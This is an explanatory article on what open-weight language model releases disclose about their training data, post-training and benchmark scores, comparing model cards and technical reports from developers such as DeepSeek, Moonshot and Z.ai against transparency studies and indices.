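# How open-weight language model releases document post-training and evaluation

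## What is published with an open-weight model?

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight language model. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A computer needs only the weights and a modest amount of code to generate the model's answers. The files can be large. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

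A developer who releases a model's weights also publishes a short model card, a launch post, a licence, and often a longer technical report. A table of test scores tends to appear in several of these. Outsiders can test the weights themselves, but they depend on the documents to learn what data the model was trained on and in what order, because testing reveals little about either.

### Open weights and full openness

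The weights are enough to run a model and train it further. Reproducing the model also requires the training data, code and recipe, and a release that includes all of these is a fully open model. Lambert (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Open Language Models*, though he calls fully open models "open source", and he describes a spectrum between open-weight and fully open models. He places Nvidia's Nemotron series in the middle because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it.

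Developers use the terms "open source" and "open weights" more loosely. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls its model "open-source" in its opening, though the company released it under its own modified licence. Amazon's *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) announced "a fully open-weights model", which means only that all the weights are available. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

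The Chinese developer Moonshot leads in open-weight models as of early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks its Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 368 for the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. The other large Chinese developers are DeepSeek (the V4 models), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM-5.3), MiniMax (M3) and Alibaba (the Qwen series). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gained likes faster than any earlier release on Hugging Face, the site where most of these developers post their weights. Other American models include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines Lab's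 Inkling models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is now more than a year old. Mistral, in France, has Mistral Large 4.

Fewer developers release fully open models, and these models are generally smaller. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo models, including the reasoning model Olmo 3 (November 2025). EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the Marin project have released other fully open models, and a Swiss public consortium has published a national model with its weights, data and training code.

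### How a developer builds a model

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The developer collects a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code), splits it into word fragments called tokens, and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Each wrong prediction shifts the weights a little. The text needs no labels, because the next token is the right answer. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pre-train an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a document fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

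Mid-training keeps the prediction task used in pre-training but switches to a smaller, better selection of data, typically heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions. Developers often also use this stage to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The boundary with pre-training is vague, and some developers call the same work continued pre-training or annealing. A published base model has often already been through this stage, so it may have seen many exam-style problems with their answers.

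Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, reasoner or agent, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but it is corrected only on the tokens of the answer, with the prompt as context. People can write the answers, but another model, called the teacher, often does, which makes the process a form of distillation. For example, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 write detailed solutions to problems, then fine-tuned two much smaller models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on those solutions. This required only the teachers' ordinary text output. Other kinds of distillation also use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token, which gives the student model more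 to learn from but requires deeper access to the teacher.

Preference optimisation trains qualities that have no single correct answer, such as tone, helpfulness or when to refuse. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Some developers first train a reward model on these choices and then train the main model to get high reward scores, while others train the main model directly on the pairs. A reward model only approximates the judges' choices, so training against it for long enough can produce answers that score well without being any better.

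In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The score may come from a reward model, so this stage overlaps with preference optimisation, and developers divide the two differently. For mathematics and programming, the score is more often a verifiable reward, based on whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests. For agents, an attempt can involve hundreds of steps with real tools inside an isolated computer, and the supporting software becomes a large project. Z.ai publishes the software it uses, Slime, and names it on the series page, *GLM 5*. Developers can also repeat or rearrange the training stages. They can return to fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, or train several specialists and distil them into one model.

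### The documents

The launch post normally comes first and can appear days before everything else. It is a page on the developer's site with headline scores, demonstrations and prices, written for customers and journalists. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and more detail in a later technical report. Both then appeared, along with parts of the company's infrastructure code, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Until the weights were released, readers could not use them to check Moonshot's scores. Moonshot also introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on 23 October, but did not release its weights until 4 November.

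The model card is the front page of the model's repository. On Hugging Face, it appears alongside a list of files and a discussion forum, below machine-readable labels for the licence, task and software library. Its main readers are engineers who want to run the model, and much of a typical card consists of installation commands and settings. Developers can edit a card after release. The changelog in Moonshot's card for Kimi K2.5 lists two corrections from January 2026, one of which removed a default instruction that might have confused users.

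The developer's technical report describes the model's architecture, training and tests, and runs from a dozen pages to well over a hundred. Researchers and competing laboratories read it. Developers who explain their post-training usually do so there.

Developers publish system cards mainly for closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish them with major releases, and the cards cover capability and safety tests of the model and the safeguards around it. Open-weight developers also use these cards as a source of competitors' scores. In Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.6*, three competitors' scores on one search benchmark come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

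The licence sets out what a user may do with the model. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, both of which allow almost any use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, covering the weights, the code and the documentation. According to Lambert, it requires firms that sell access to the running model to have a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

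### Where the scores come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The harness is the software that puts those tasks to the model, gives it any tools it may use, and marks what comes back. A model's score belongs to the combination. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 in a harness called Terminus-2 and 82.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, in the figures that Z.ai gives in the model's card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. (Z.ai also lifted the time limit for the second run, so the harness may not account for the whole gap.)

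A first-party result is a score that a model's developer reports from its own run, and a third-party result comes from anyone else. Kimi K3 has both on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Moonshot measured 67.5 with its own harness, and the benchmark's official leaderboard lists 67.3 with a different one. Most release tables mix the two kinds of result. Amazon's table for Ergo does too, but it marks every score from an independently run leaderboard with a dagger. The unmarked scores include Amazon's own tests of rival models, such as 77.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE. These are also third-party results, but they come from a company with a competing model.

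### What a model card was meant to contain

A group of researchers, mostly at Google, first proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about harm to people whom a model served badly. Commercial face recognition systems had failed more often on darker-skinned women, and users found out only after the systems were on sale. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted the record to give readers, from engineers to the people affected by a model's decisions, test results split by group and by combinations of groups. The table compares the nine sections they proposed with *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for the model of that name.

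| Proposed section | What it should hold | What Moonshot gives for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training methods, licence, contact | Detailed architecture table, licence, contact address, link to the full report; no release date and very little on training |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Strengths such as long coding sessions and office work; nothing out of scope |
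| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may change performance | No groups of people; a second harness for a few benchmarks |
| Metrics | Measures, reasons for choosing them, treatment of uncertainty | Measures named for some tests; some averages over several runs, but no error bars |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Benchmark names, with versions or subsets for some; two are in-house |
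| Training data | As much detail as for evaluation data, where possible | Nothing |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | One overall score on most of 45 benchmarks, beside five other models |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, mitigations | Nothing |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests needed | Notes on test conditions and on correct use; no list of the model's weaknesses |

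Moonshot's footnotes describe test conditions more exactly than the two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues. In them, Moonshot names the harness for many of the coding scores and warns that Claude Fable 5 fell back to a substitute on 35% of the tasks in one test, which may have lowered its result. There is almost nothing about how Moonshot made the model. Two sentences touch on post-training. One places the start of low-precision training at the fine-tuning stage, and the other concerns how the model handles its earlier reasoning in a conversation. NVIDIA wrote its own card for Kimi K3 on a template with fields for the size, collection and labelling of the training data, and had to enter "Undisclosed" in each.

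Part of the mismatch comes from the kind of model being documented. Error rates by age and gender suit a smile detector, one of the 2018 examples, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for an agent that writes software. The sections on training data and risk apply at least as well to a general-purpose model, so this difference does not excuse leaving them empty. However, the original proposal allowed that developers might be unable to share training data. Its second sample card, for a filter that detects toxic comments, described the data as proprietary and gave only a general account of its sources. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, has a separate data card for the dataset, alongside a model card that still covers risks and mitigations.

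### Point releases and inherited reports

Developers now update a model every few months without writing a new technical report each time. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. The GLM-5.2 card has its own scores and footnotes, but it links to the GLM-5 technical report, and Z.ai asks anyone who uses GLM-5.2 in research to cite that report. The series page gives the same citation for all the GLM-5 models.

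A point release can differ substantially from the model before it. GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 on DeepSWE, compared with 18 for its immediate predecessor, GLM-5.1. On CritPt, a benchmark of reasoning problems, it scored 20.9, compared with 4.6. The training presumably changed a good deal between the two. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.2 describes a longer context window and some changes to the architecture, but not the training data or the post-training behind those gains. The card cites an account of an earlier model, and readers have to guess how much of it still applies.

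When Yu and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as a teacher, they sensibly cited the GLM-5 report for the model family and the GLM-5.2 card for anything specific to that version. Moonshot's card for Kimi K2.6 similarly refers readers to the Kimi K2.5 technical report for the system prompts used in its tests. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release. The first version of their toxicity filter did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for either would have misled users of the other.

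Licences can also change between versions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as having no regional limits. Two months later, it released GLM-5.3 under a custom licence with a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold.

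## How much do release documents disclose overall?

Researchers have counted the disclosures in release documents in several ways, with similar results. Developers of open-weight models usually give the model's size, the amount of training text and a list of scores, but they rarely describe the data or the training in enough detail for anyone else to repeat the work. Developers of fully open models disclose about three times as much as developers of open-weight models on the one checklist that compares the two groups directly. No study seems to have counted disclosures about post-training separately.

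### Technical reports

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) has the most detailed count of what technical reports contain. Türkoğlu started with the 171 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used software package for running open models, on 13 November 2026. The library's documentation links to a paper for 91 of them. Removing duplicates, papers from before 2020 and papers about a single component left 64 reports. Türkoğlu drew 40 of these at random, spread across the years.

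Of the 40 reports, 29 give the number of tokens used in pre-training and 12 give the compute, or the amount of calculation used in training. Only two, the reports for MVP (2022) and Ai2's OLMoE (2024), describe the mixture of training data well enough for another team to rebuild it. The OLMoE report is the only one that discloses all three. It includes a table of data sources and reports a total of 5.133 trillion tokens and a training time of about ten days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

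Türkoğlu also looked at what the developers presented as new. Developers often credit a model's performance to a change in its design or training. The direct test of such a claim is an ablation, in which the developer trains the model with and without the change, keeping the size, data and number of tokens the same. Twelve of the reports claim nothing new of this kind. The other 28 make 73 claims in total, 19 of which come with an ablation. For another 20, the developer compared two models that also differed in other ways, and for the remaining 34 there is no comparison.

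An untested change may still have helped, but earlier research gives some reason for doubt. Researchers whom Türkoğlu cites tried many proposed changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models, in a single codebase and found that most brought no improvement. Counting by claim also makes developers look a little worse than counting by report. Eleven of the 28 reports include a proper test of at least one of their claims, and four include one for every claim. The LongCat-Flash report alone accounts for nine of the 27 claims from 2025 and has no ablation for any of them.

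The score tables have similar gaps. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other documents. They reran every rival model under one setup in only eight. Eight reports include a third-party test. Four mention more than one training run, but all four predate 2024, so readers of recent reports can't tell how much a score would change if the developer trained the same model again.

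The sample includes five reports from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The table compares them with OLMoE. All six give a token count.

| Report | Novelty claims | Claims with an ablation | Rivals rerun under one setup | Data mixture | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 | 2 | All | Partial | Given |
| MiniMax (2025) | 3 | 1 | Some | Partial | Not given |
| GLM-4 MoE (2025) | 2 | 0 | Not reported | Partial | Not given |
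| Kimi Linear (2025) | 2 | 1 | All | Partial | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 3 | 0 | Some | Partial | Not given |
| OLMoE (2024) | 4 | 4 | All | Full | Given |

DeepSeek disclosed less for V4 than for V3. For V3, it reported ablations for two of its three claims, reran all the rival models and gave the compute. For V4, it reported no comparisons for its three claims and did not give the compute. Two reports are weak evidence of a trend, though V4 is one of the main open-weight models of 2026.

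Türkoğlu's exact numbers warrant caution because language models did the coding and no human has checked the results. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report and gave a quotation for every value. A script confirmed that the quotations were in the text, but it could not check whether the coder had understood the passage. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements on 33 of the 73 claims, including seven of the 19 that count as properly tested.

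The coders agreed least on the data mixture, where Cohen's kappa was 0.30, compared with 0.81 for token counts and 0.88 for compute (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Türkoğlu calls the count of two the least certain number in the paper. But the coders disagreed on only ten of the 40 reports. Even if the third model had coded all ten as full disclosure, the count would have been at most 12, so most reports would still have fallen short.

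The age of the sample matters more for readers interested in current models. Nine of the reports date from 2020 to 2022 and cover models such as ELECTRA and BigBird, which predate today's assistants. Only two date from 2026. The 80 architectures without a linked paper, which are the least documented, were not eligible, so the sample probably overstates how much developers as a group disclose. Türkoğlu scored each report on five standards: an ablation for every claim, more than one run, a rerun of all rivals, a third-party test, and full disclosure of data, tokens and compute. The recent reports did no better than the old ones, and none of the 12 from 2025 and 2026 met more than one standard. OLMoE, ELECTRA and a multilingual model called X-MOD met three each, the most in the sample, and 24 of the 40 reports met none.

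### Open-weight and fully open releases

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no items about pre-training. They read the official model cards, code repositories and dataset documentation as well as the reports, because developers may put details there that the reports omit. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24. The other 14, which come with substantial access to training data and code and roughly correspond to fully open models, averaged 16.07. The highest score among the open-weight releases was 10, and the lowest among the others was 14.

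Some of that gap arises because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases partly by whether the training code and data were available, and a few of the 24 items award points for the same thing. But those items probably can't explain all of a difference of nearly 11 points. Developers who publish their data and code also tend to describe how and why they filtered the data, which many open-weight developers leave out.

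Across the study's 24 pairs of successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama went from 10 to 6 and then up to 8. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but for different disclosures. Ai2 gained three points for the newer model, including one for describing its web crawling, and lost three others, including one for the compute used in the final training run.

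Islam and Zaman counted an older document only if the developer had stated that the relevant details still applied to the new release. This rule is strict but sensible for point releases. Under it, the GLM-5.2 card's link to the GLM-5 report would not be enough for the report to count.

The scoring method is stronger than Türkoğlu's in one respect, because both authors checked every item after ChatGPT coded it. But since they were reviewing existing codes, they have no measure of how often two independent readers would agree. They also chose the releases themselves, so the averages describe only those releases.

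### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Islam and Zaman took their 24 items from a larger checklist, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that make foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies' flagship models on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator the company satisfied.

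The indicators follow a model from its ingredients to its users:

- **Upstream (34 indicators):** the sources, processing and make-up of the training data, the compute and energy, the stages of training, the training code and the cost.
- **Model (30):** the architecture, capabilities and risks, the tests of each, and the way the company releases and updates the model.
- **Downstream (36):** who uses the model and for what, the rules on use and how the company enforces them, and what happens after an incident.

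Many of the indicators have little to do with release documents. A company can earn points for a whistleblower policy or a list of its government contracts. Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Five of the 13 flagship models were open-weight, and their developers fell into two groups. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66, for an average of 81. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, for an average of 30. (The paper later gives averages of 82.5 and 25.3, which do not match the company scores.) All five did well on basic facts about the model, such as its architecture, many of which anyone could work out from the weights. They differed most on data, compute and use. DeepSeek,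 Meta and Alibaba each earned one of the five points for the properties of the training data, by giving its size. IBM earned all five points and AI21 Labs earned none, though much of AI21 Labs' lead over the other three came from describing how it had acquired its data.

The way Wan and colleagues gathered the information probably exaggerates this split. They asked each company to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta did so, while the team compiled the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average, in part because they could include facts they had never published. For 59% of the upstream indicators, no company without its own report earned the point. IBM's score of 95 therefore partly reflects what IBM told the index team, and someone who reads only its Granite model card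 would learn less. Meta also wrote its own report but scored only 31, so writing a report doesn't fully explain the split.

The average score across all companies in the index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Most of the 2025 drop comes from a change in which companies were included. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index for the first time, with an average of 21.5. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions went from an average of about 55 to 49. Mistral accounts for most of this decline. It dropped 37 points after its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one and it stopped writing its own report. The other eight companies fell by around two points on average, although IBM rose by 31 and Meta fell by 29.

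Even the comparison of the same companies is rough, because the indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones and 55 are new. Many requirements became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for during post-training. A few requirements became easier to satisfy, such as the one for data sources, where a company now has to name only its five largest of each kind.

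Some companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to give, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. Meta described the stages and objectives of training for Llama 2, but it released Llama 4 without a technical report and lost the points for both. These cases fit the pattern that Islam and Zaman found when they compared successive releases.

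The index also leaves out many of the developers who matter most for open weights in 2026. Moonshot and MiniMax are not among the companies scored. Z.ai did not reply to the team's request, and Nvidia declined. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the project. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. A citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the paper on the 2025 edition, which an academic journal published in 2026.

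### Model cards in bulk

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, and several groups have studied thousands of their cards. In an early study, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards. They found that most models with substantial downloads had a card, but that the cards varied widely in how informative they were. In an experiment, they also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association between adding the cards and higher weekly downloads.

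The largest study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models. About two thirds had a model card, and the median card was 238 words long. When someone fine-tuned or compressed an existing model and uploaded the result, the new card was on average about half as long as the original's. Around 30% of the cards for these derivative models contained wording that marked them as automatically generated.

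A model card's length alone doesn't show whether it discloses enough. Someone who compresses a Qwen model to fit on a laptop has little to add beyond the method and a link to the original. Someone who fine-tunes a model has more to explain, because the new training data can change how the model behaves, and the original card doesn't describe that data.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular models with the rest, using 66,909 models on the site in February 2026. It included only models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 megabytes and had two or more likes. The most downloaded tenth had a median card length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. The reason for these differences isn't clear. Good documentation may attract users, as the experiment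 by Liang and colleagues hints, but well-known companies also have the staff to write long cards and a ready audience.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The mix of models changed over the same period. Small models that classify text or compare its meaning, such as BERT, dominated the earlier downloads, and image generators and large language models took a growing share later. The drop therefore doesn't show how much developers of any one kind of model changed what they disclose.

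Only one of these bulk studies graded how fully the cards cover each topic. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) marked each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias or on uses to avoid, but often only in passing. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so finding the same fact in two cards can take some work.

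The sample mixes many types of model, and a hundred cards is a small number for a site of that size. The numbers for the cards are more useful than the second part of the paper, in which Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models automatically. A search tool collected public documents, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. The scoring cost under $3. The paper does not compare those votes with human readers' judgements, and it states a total of 23 items, but its scoring table has 36.

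### Why the counts differ

Depending on the standard a study applies, the same release documents can be used to argue that nearly every developer discloses its data and tests, or that almost none does. A study can check whether a document mentions a topic, whether the information is adequate, or whether an outsider could use it to repeat the work. The number of developers who meet the standard falls steeply as it gets stricter. In Türkoğlu's sample, 33 of the 40 reports describe the data mixture at least partially, but only two give enough detail to rebuild it. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to rerun the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

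Measured disclosure also depends on which documents are read. Türkoğlu's coders read only the technical reports, and they recorded that the original OLMo report did not describe its data mixture. Islam and Zaman also read repositories and dataset documentation, and they judged that outsiders could replicate the data for every release in their more open group, which includes the OLMo family. Both results can be right, because Ai2 had put the information outside the report. Islam and Zaman's approach is the better guide to what is public anywhere, while Türkoğlu's shows what the report alone provides.

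Scores also depend on what the researchers consider important. In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and about 80% in the automated part of the Transparency Atlas. In the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks and 15% to data. In the Index, Wan and colleagues gave 34 of the 100 points to the inputs and methods of training, and xAI earned at most three of those. A company that publishes long safety documents and almost nothing about training will therefore do well in the Atlas and badly in the Index. The two studies may also have looked at different versions of xAI's model, since one scored Grok 3 and the other reviewed the documents for Grok 4.1.

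For open-weight models, the adequacy and reproducibility counts are more informative because readers depend on the documents for facts about training, and a heading in a model card helps them only if the section under it contains useful information.

### Post-training

None of these studies separately counts what developers disclose about post-training. Islam and Zaman deliberately gave no credit for information about instruction tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Türkoğlu recorded the data mixture and token count for pre-training but had no matching items for later stages. Some of the 73 novelty claims concern training methods, but the published totals don't separate pre-training from post-training. The scoring table in the Transparency Atlas has no entry for post-training either.

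The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to measuring overall disclosure. Seven of the 13 companies it covers listed the capabilities they targeted in post-training, while others described what their models could do without making clear whether they had trained for it. Eight companies, including the open-weight developers AI21 Labs, DeepSeek and IBM, listed the safety measures they added during post-training. The other two open-weight developers, Alibaba and Meta, did not. Roughly half of the companies disclosed the stages of training and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions. The index also has indicators for human-written and synthetic data, both common in post-training, but these don't separate post-training from the rest of training.

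No indicator separately covers the prompts used in reinforcement learning, the reward model or the number of preference pairs. A company could therefore move up or down the index without any change in how well it documents those steps. IBM was the only company to give a cost for post-training. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments, the same amount it spent on the final pre-training run.

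## What do they say about training data?

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a technical report of more than 50 pages, describes the pre-training data for the V4 models in two paragraphs. It is still the fullest of the three documents compared below. The other two are Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 and its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Maier (2026) examines in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

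| Topic | DeepSeek-V4 technical report | Kimi K3 model card | Kimi K3.1 Pro launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash, 33 trillion for V4-Pro | Not given | Not given |
| Sources | Broad categories such as web pages, code and long documents | Not given | Not given |
| Mixture | No proportions | Not given | Not given |
| Cut-off date | Not given | Not given | Not given |
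| Filtering | Removal of mass-produced and templated web pages | Not given | Removal of security-related material after pre-training |
| Licensed data | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| User data | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Personal data | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A gap in the table means only that the developer doesn't cover the topic when describing its data in that document. DeepSeek, for example, may well remove phone numbers or pay publishers for text. Moonshot also included more about its methods in Kimi K3's technical report.

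### DeepSeek-V4's pre-training data

DeepSeek started from the corpus it had built for V3 and mostly kept the same methods for preparing the text, so a reader also has to read the V3 report. That report doesn't list its sources either. Türkoğlu counts both reports as describing the data mixture only partially.

DeepSeek is clearest about the amount of training data. It puts the corpus at "more than 32T tokens" and says V4-Flash, the smaller model, trained on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. A training run can be longer than the corpus because developers can train a model on the same text more than once. If the corpus has fewer than 33 trillion tokens, V4-Pro must have seen some of it more than once; otherwise, there may have been no repetition. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of passes over any part of the data.

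DeepSeek doesn't report training compute, but readers can estimate it from the token count. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on each token, so 33 trillion tokens require about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. V4-Flash uses 13 billion, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴. These estimates are rough and leave out the extra compute needed for very long documents, failed runs and post-training.

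DeepSeek names mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", and calls mathematics and code core components, but it doesn't give the share of each category. Code could be a tenth of the 32-trillion-token corpus (3.2 trillion tokens) or a third of it (nearly 11 trillion), and the description would fit equally well. The multilingual part is larger than it was for V3, but DeepSeek doesn't give its size in either model or name the languages.

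DeepSeek describes its training settings far more exactly than its training data. V4-Pro's batches reached 94.4 million tokens, its learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and its text sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally a million. Another laboratory could copy these settings, but it would have to guess what data to use.

DeepSeek removed web pages that were generated in bulk or from a template. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' text gradually lose the variety of human writing. DeepSeek doesn't describe the filter or say how much it removed, so outsiders can't tell how much AI-written text remains. The filter might miss a well-edited article written by a chatbot, for example.

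DeepSeek also gave priority to long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. Many papers are free to read, but many others are behind publishers' paywalls, which raises a question about rights. DeepSeek doesn't identify the collections it used or mention any licences.

Because the data description gives no cut-off date, someone who asks V4-Pro about a recent court ruling or software version can't tell whether the model could have read about it. Users can roughly estimate the cut-off by asking about a series of dated events, but the estimate is imprecise because people keep writing about events online long after they happen.

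DeepSeek tests its V4 base models before post-training, but by then they have already been trained on what it calls agentic data, which it added during mid-training to improve coding. It doesn't define the term in that passage, but in this context it normally means records of a model working through a task with tools. A researcher who starts from a V4 base model therefore shouldn't assume it was trained only on ordinary documents such as web pages.

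DeepSeek also credits better data for some of V4's improvement. In its internal tests, the V4-Flash base model beats the older and much larger V3.2 base model on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to the architecture, the data and the training methods, but all three changed at once, so the scores can't separate their effects. V4-Flash also did worse on some tests, scoring 56.8 on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench compared with 63.9 for V3.2, despite the extra effort on code.

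Comparing the two V4 models is a little more informative, because their token counts are nearly equal and DeepSeek describes a single corpus for both. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30.1 and V4-Pro scored 55.2. Most of that gap probably comes from model size. V3.2 scored 28.3, so any changes DeepSeek made to the data between generations had a much smaller visible effect on factual recall than using a larger model did.

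### Moonshot's changing disclosures

Moonshot AI used to give token counts prominently. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report for the earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for pre-training in its abstract. Moonshot then reported a further 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5 at the start of that model's card. If Kimi K2.5 builds on all of Kimi K2's pre-training, its total is about 30 trillion tokens, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V4, although Moonshot's second batch mixed images with text.

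For Kimi K3, neither the model card nor the technical report's abstract gives a count for the training data. At launch, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. The technical report came out eleven days later. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a detailed summary of that report, Moonshot described how it collects data but did not release the datasets.

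Moonshot describes some of its training data for Kimi K3 specifically enough that another developer could try the same idea without seeing the data. When training the model on inputs of up to a million tokens, Moonshot found that length alone was not enough, because a model can handle a very long document by attending only to nearby text. So it made artificial long inputs by joining and reordering documents and smaller tasks, which forced the model to gather information from across the input.

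Moonshot AI also credits "refined training and data recipes", along with architectural changes, for a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2. According to Neurohive, this means Kimi K3 reaches the same error on held-out text with about 2.5 times less computation. The figure combines the effects of the architecture, training settings and data, so only an ablation of the data alone could show that the new data is better.

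### Post-training data

Post-training datasets are smaller than pre-training datasets and more expensive per example, and they have more influence on how a model behaves with users. Readers can learn little about one from a disclosure about the other. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open models are, scores the two separately, as "base model data" and "end user model data". The distinction is most useful when one developer fine-tunes another's base model, because one may publish its data and the other may not.

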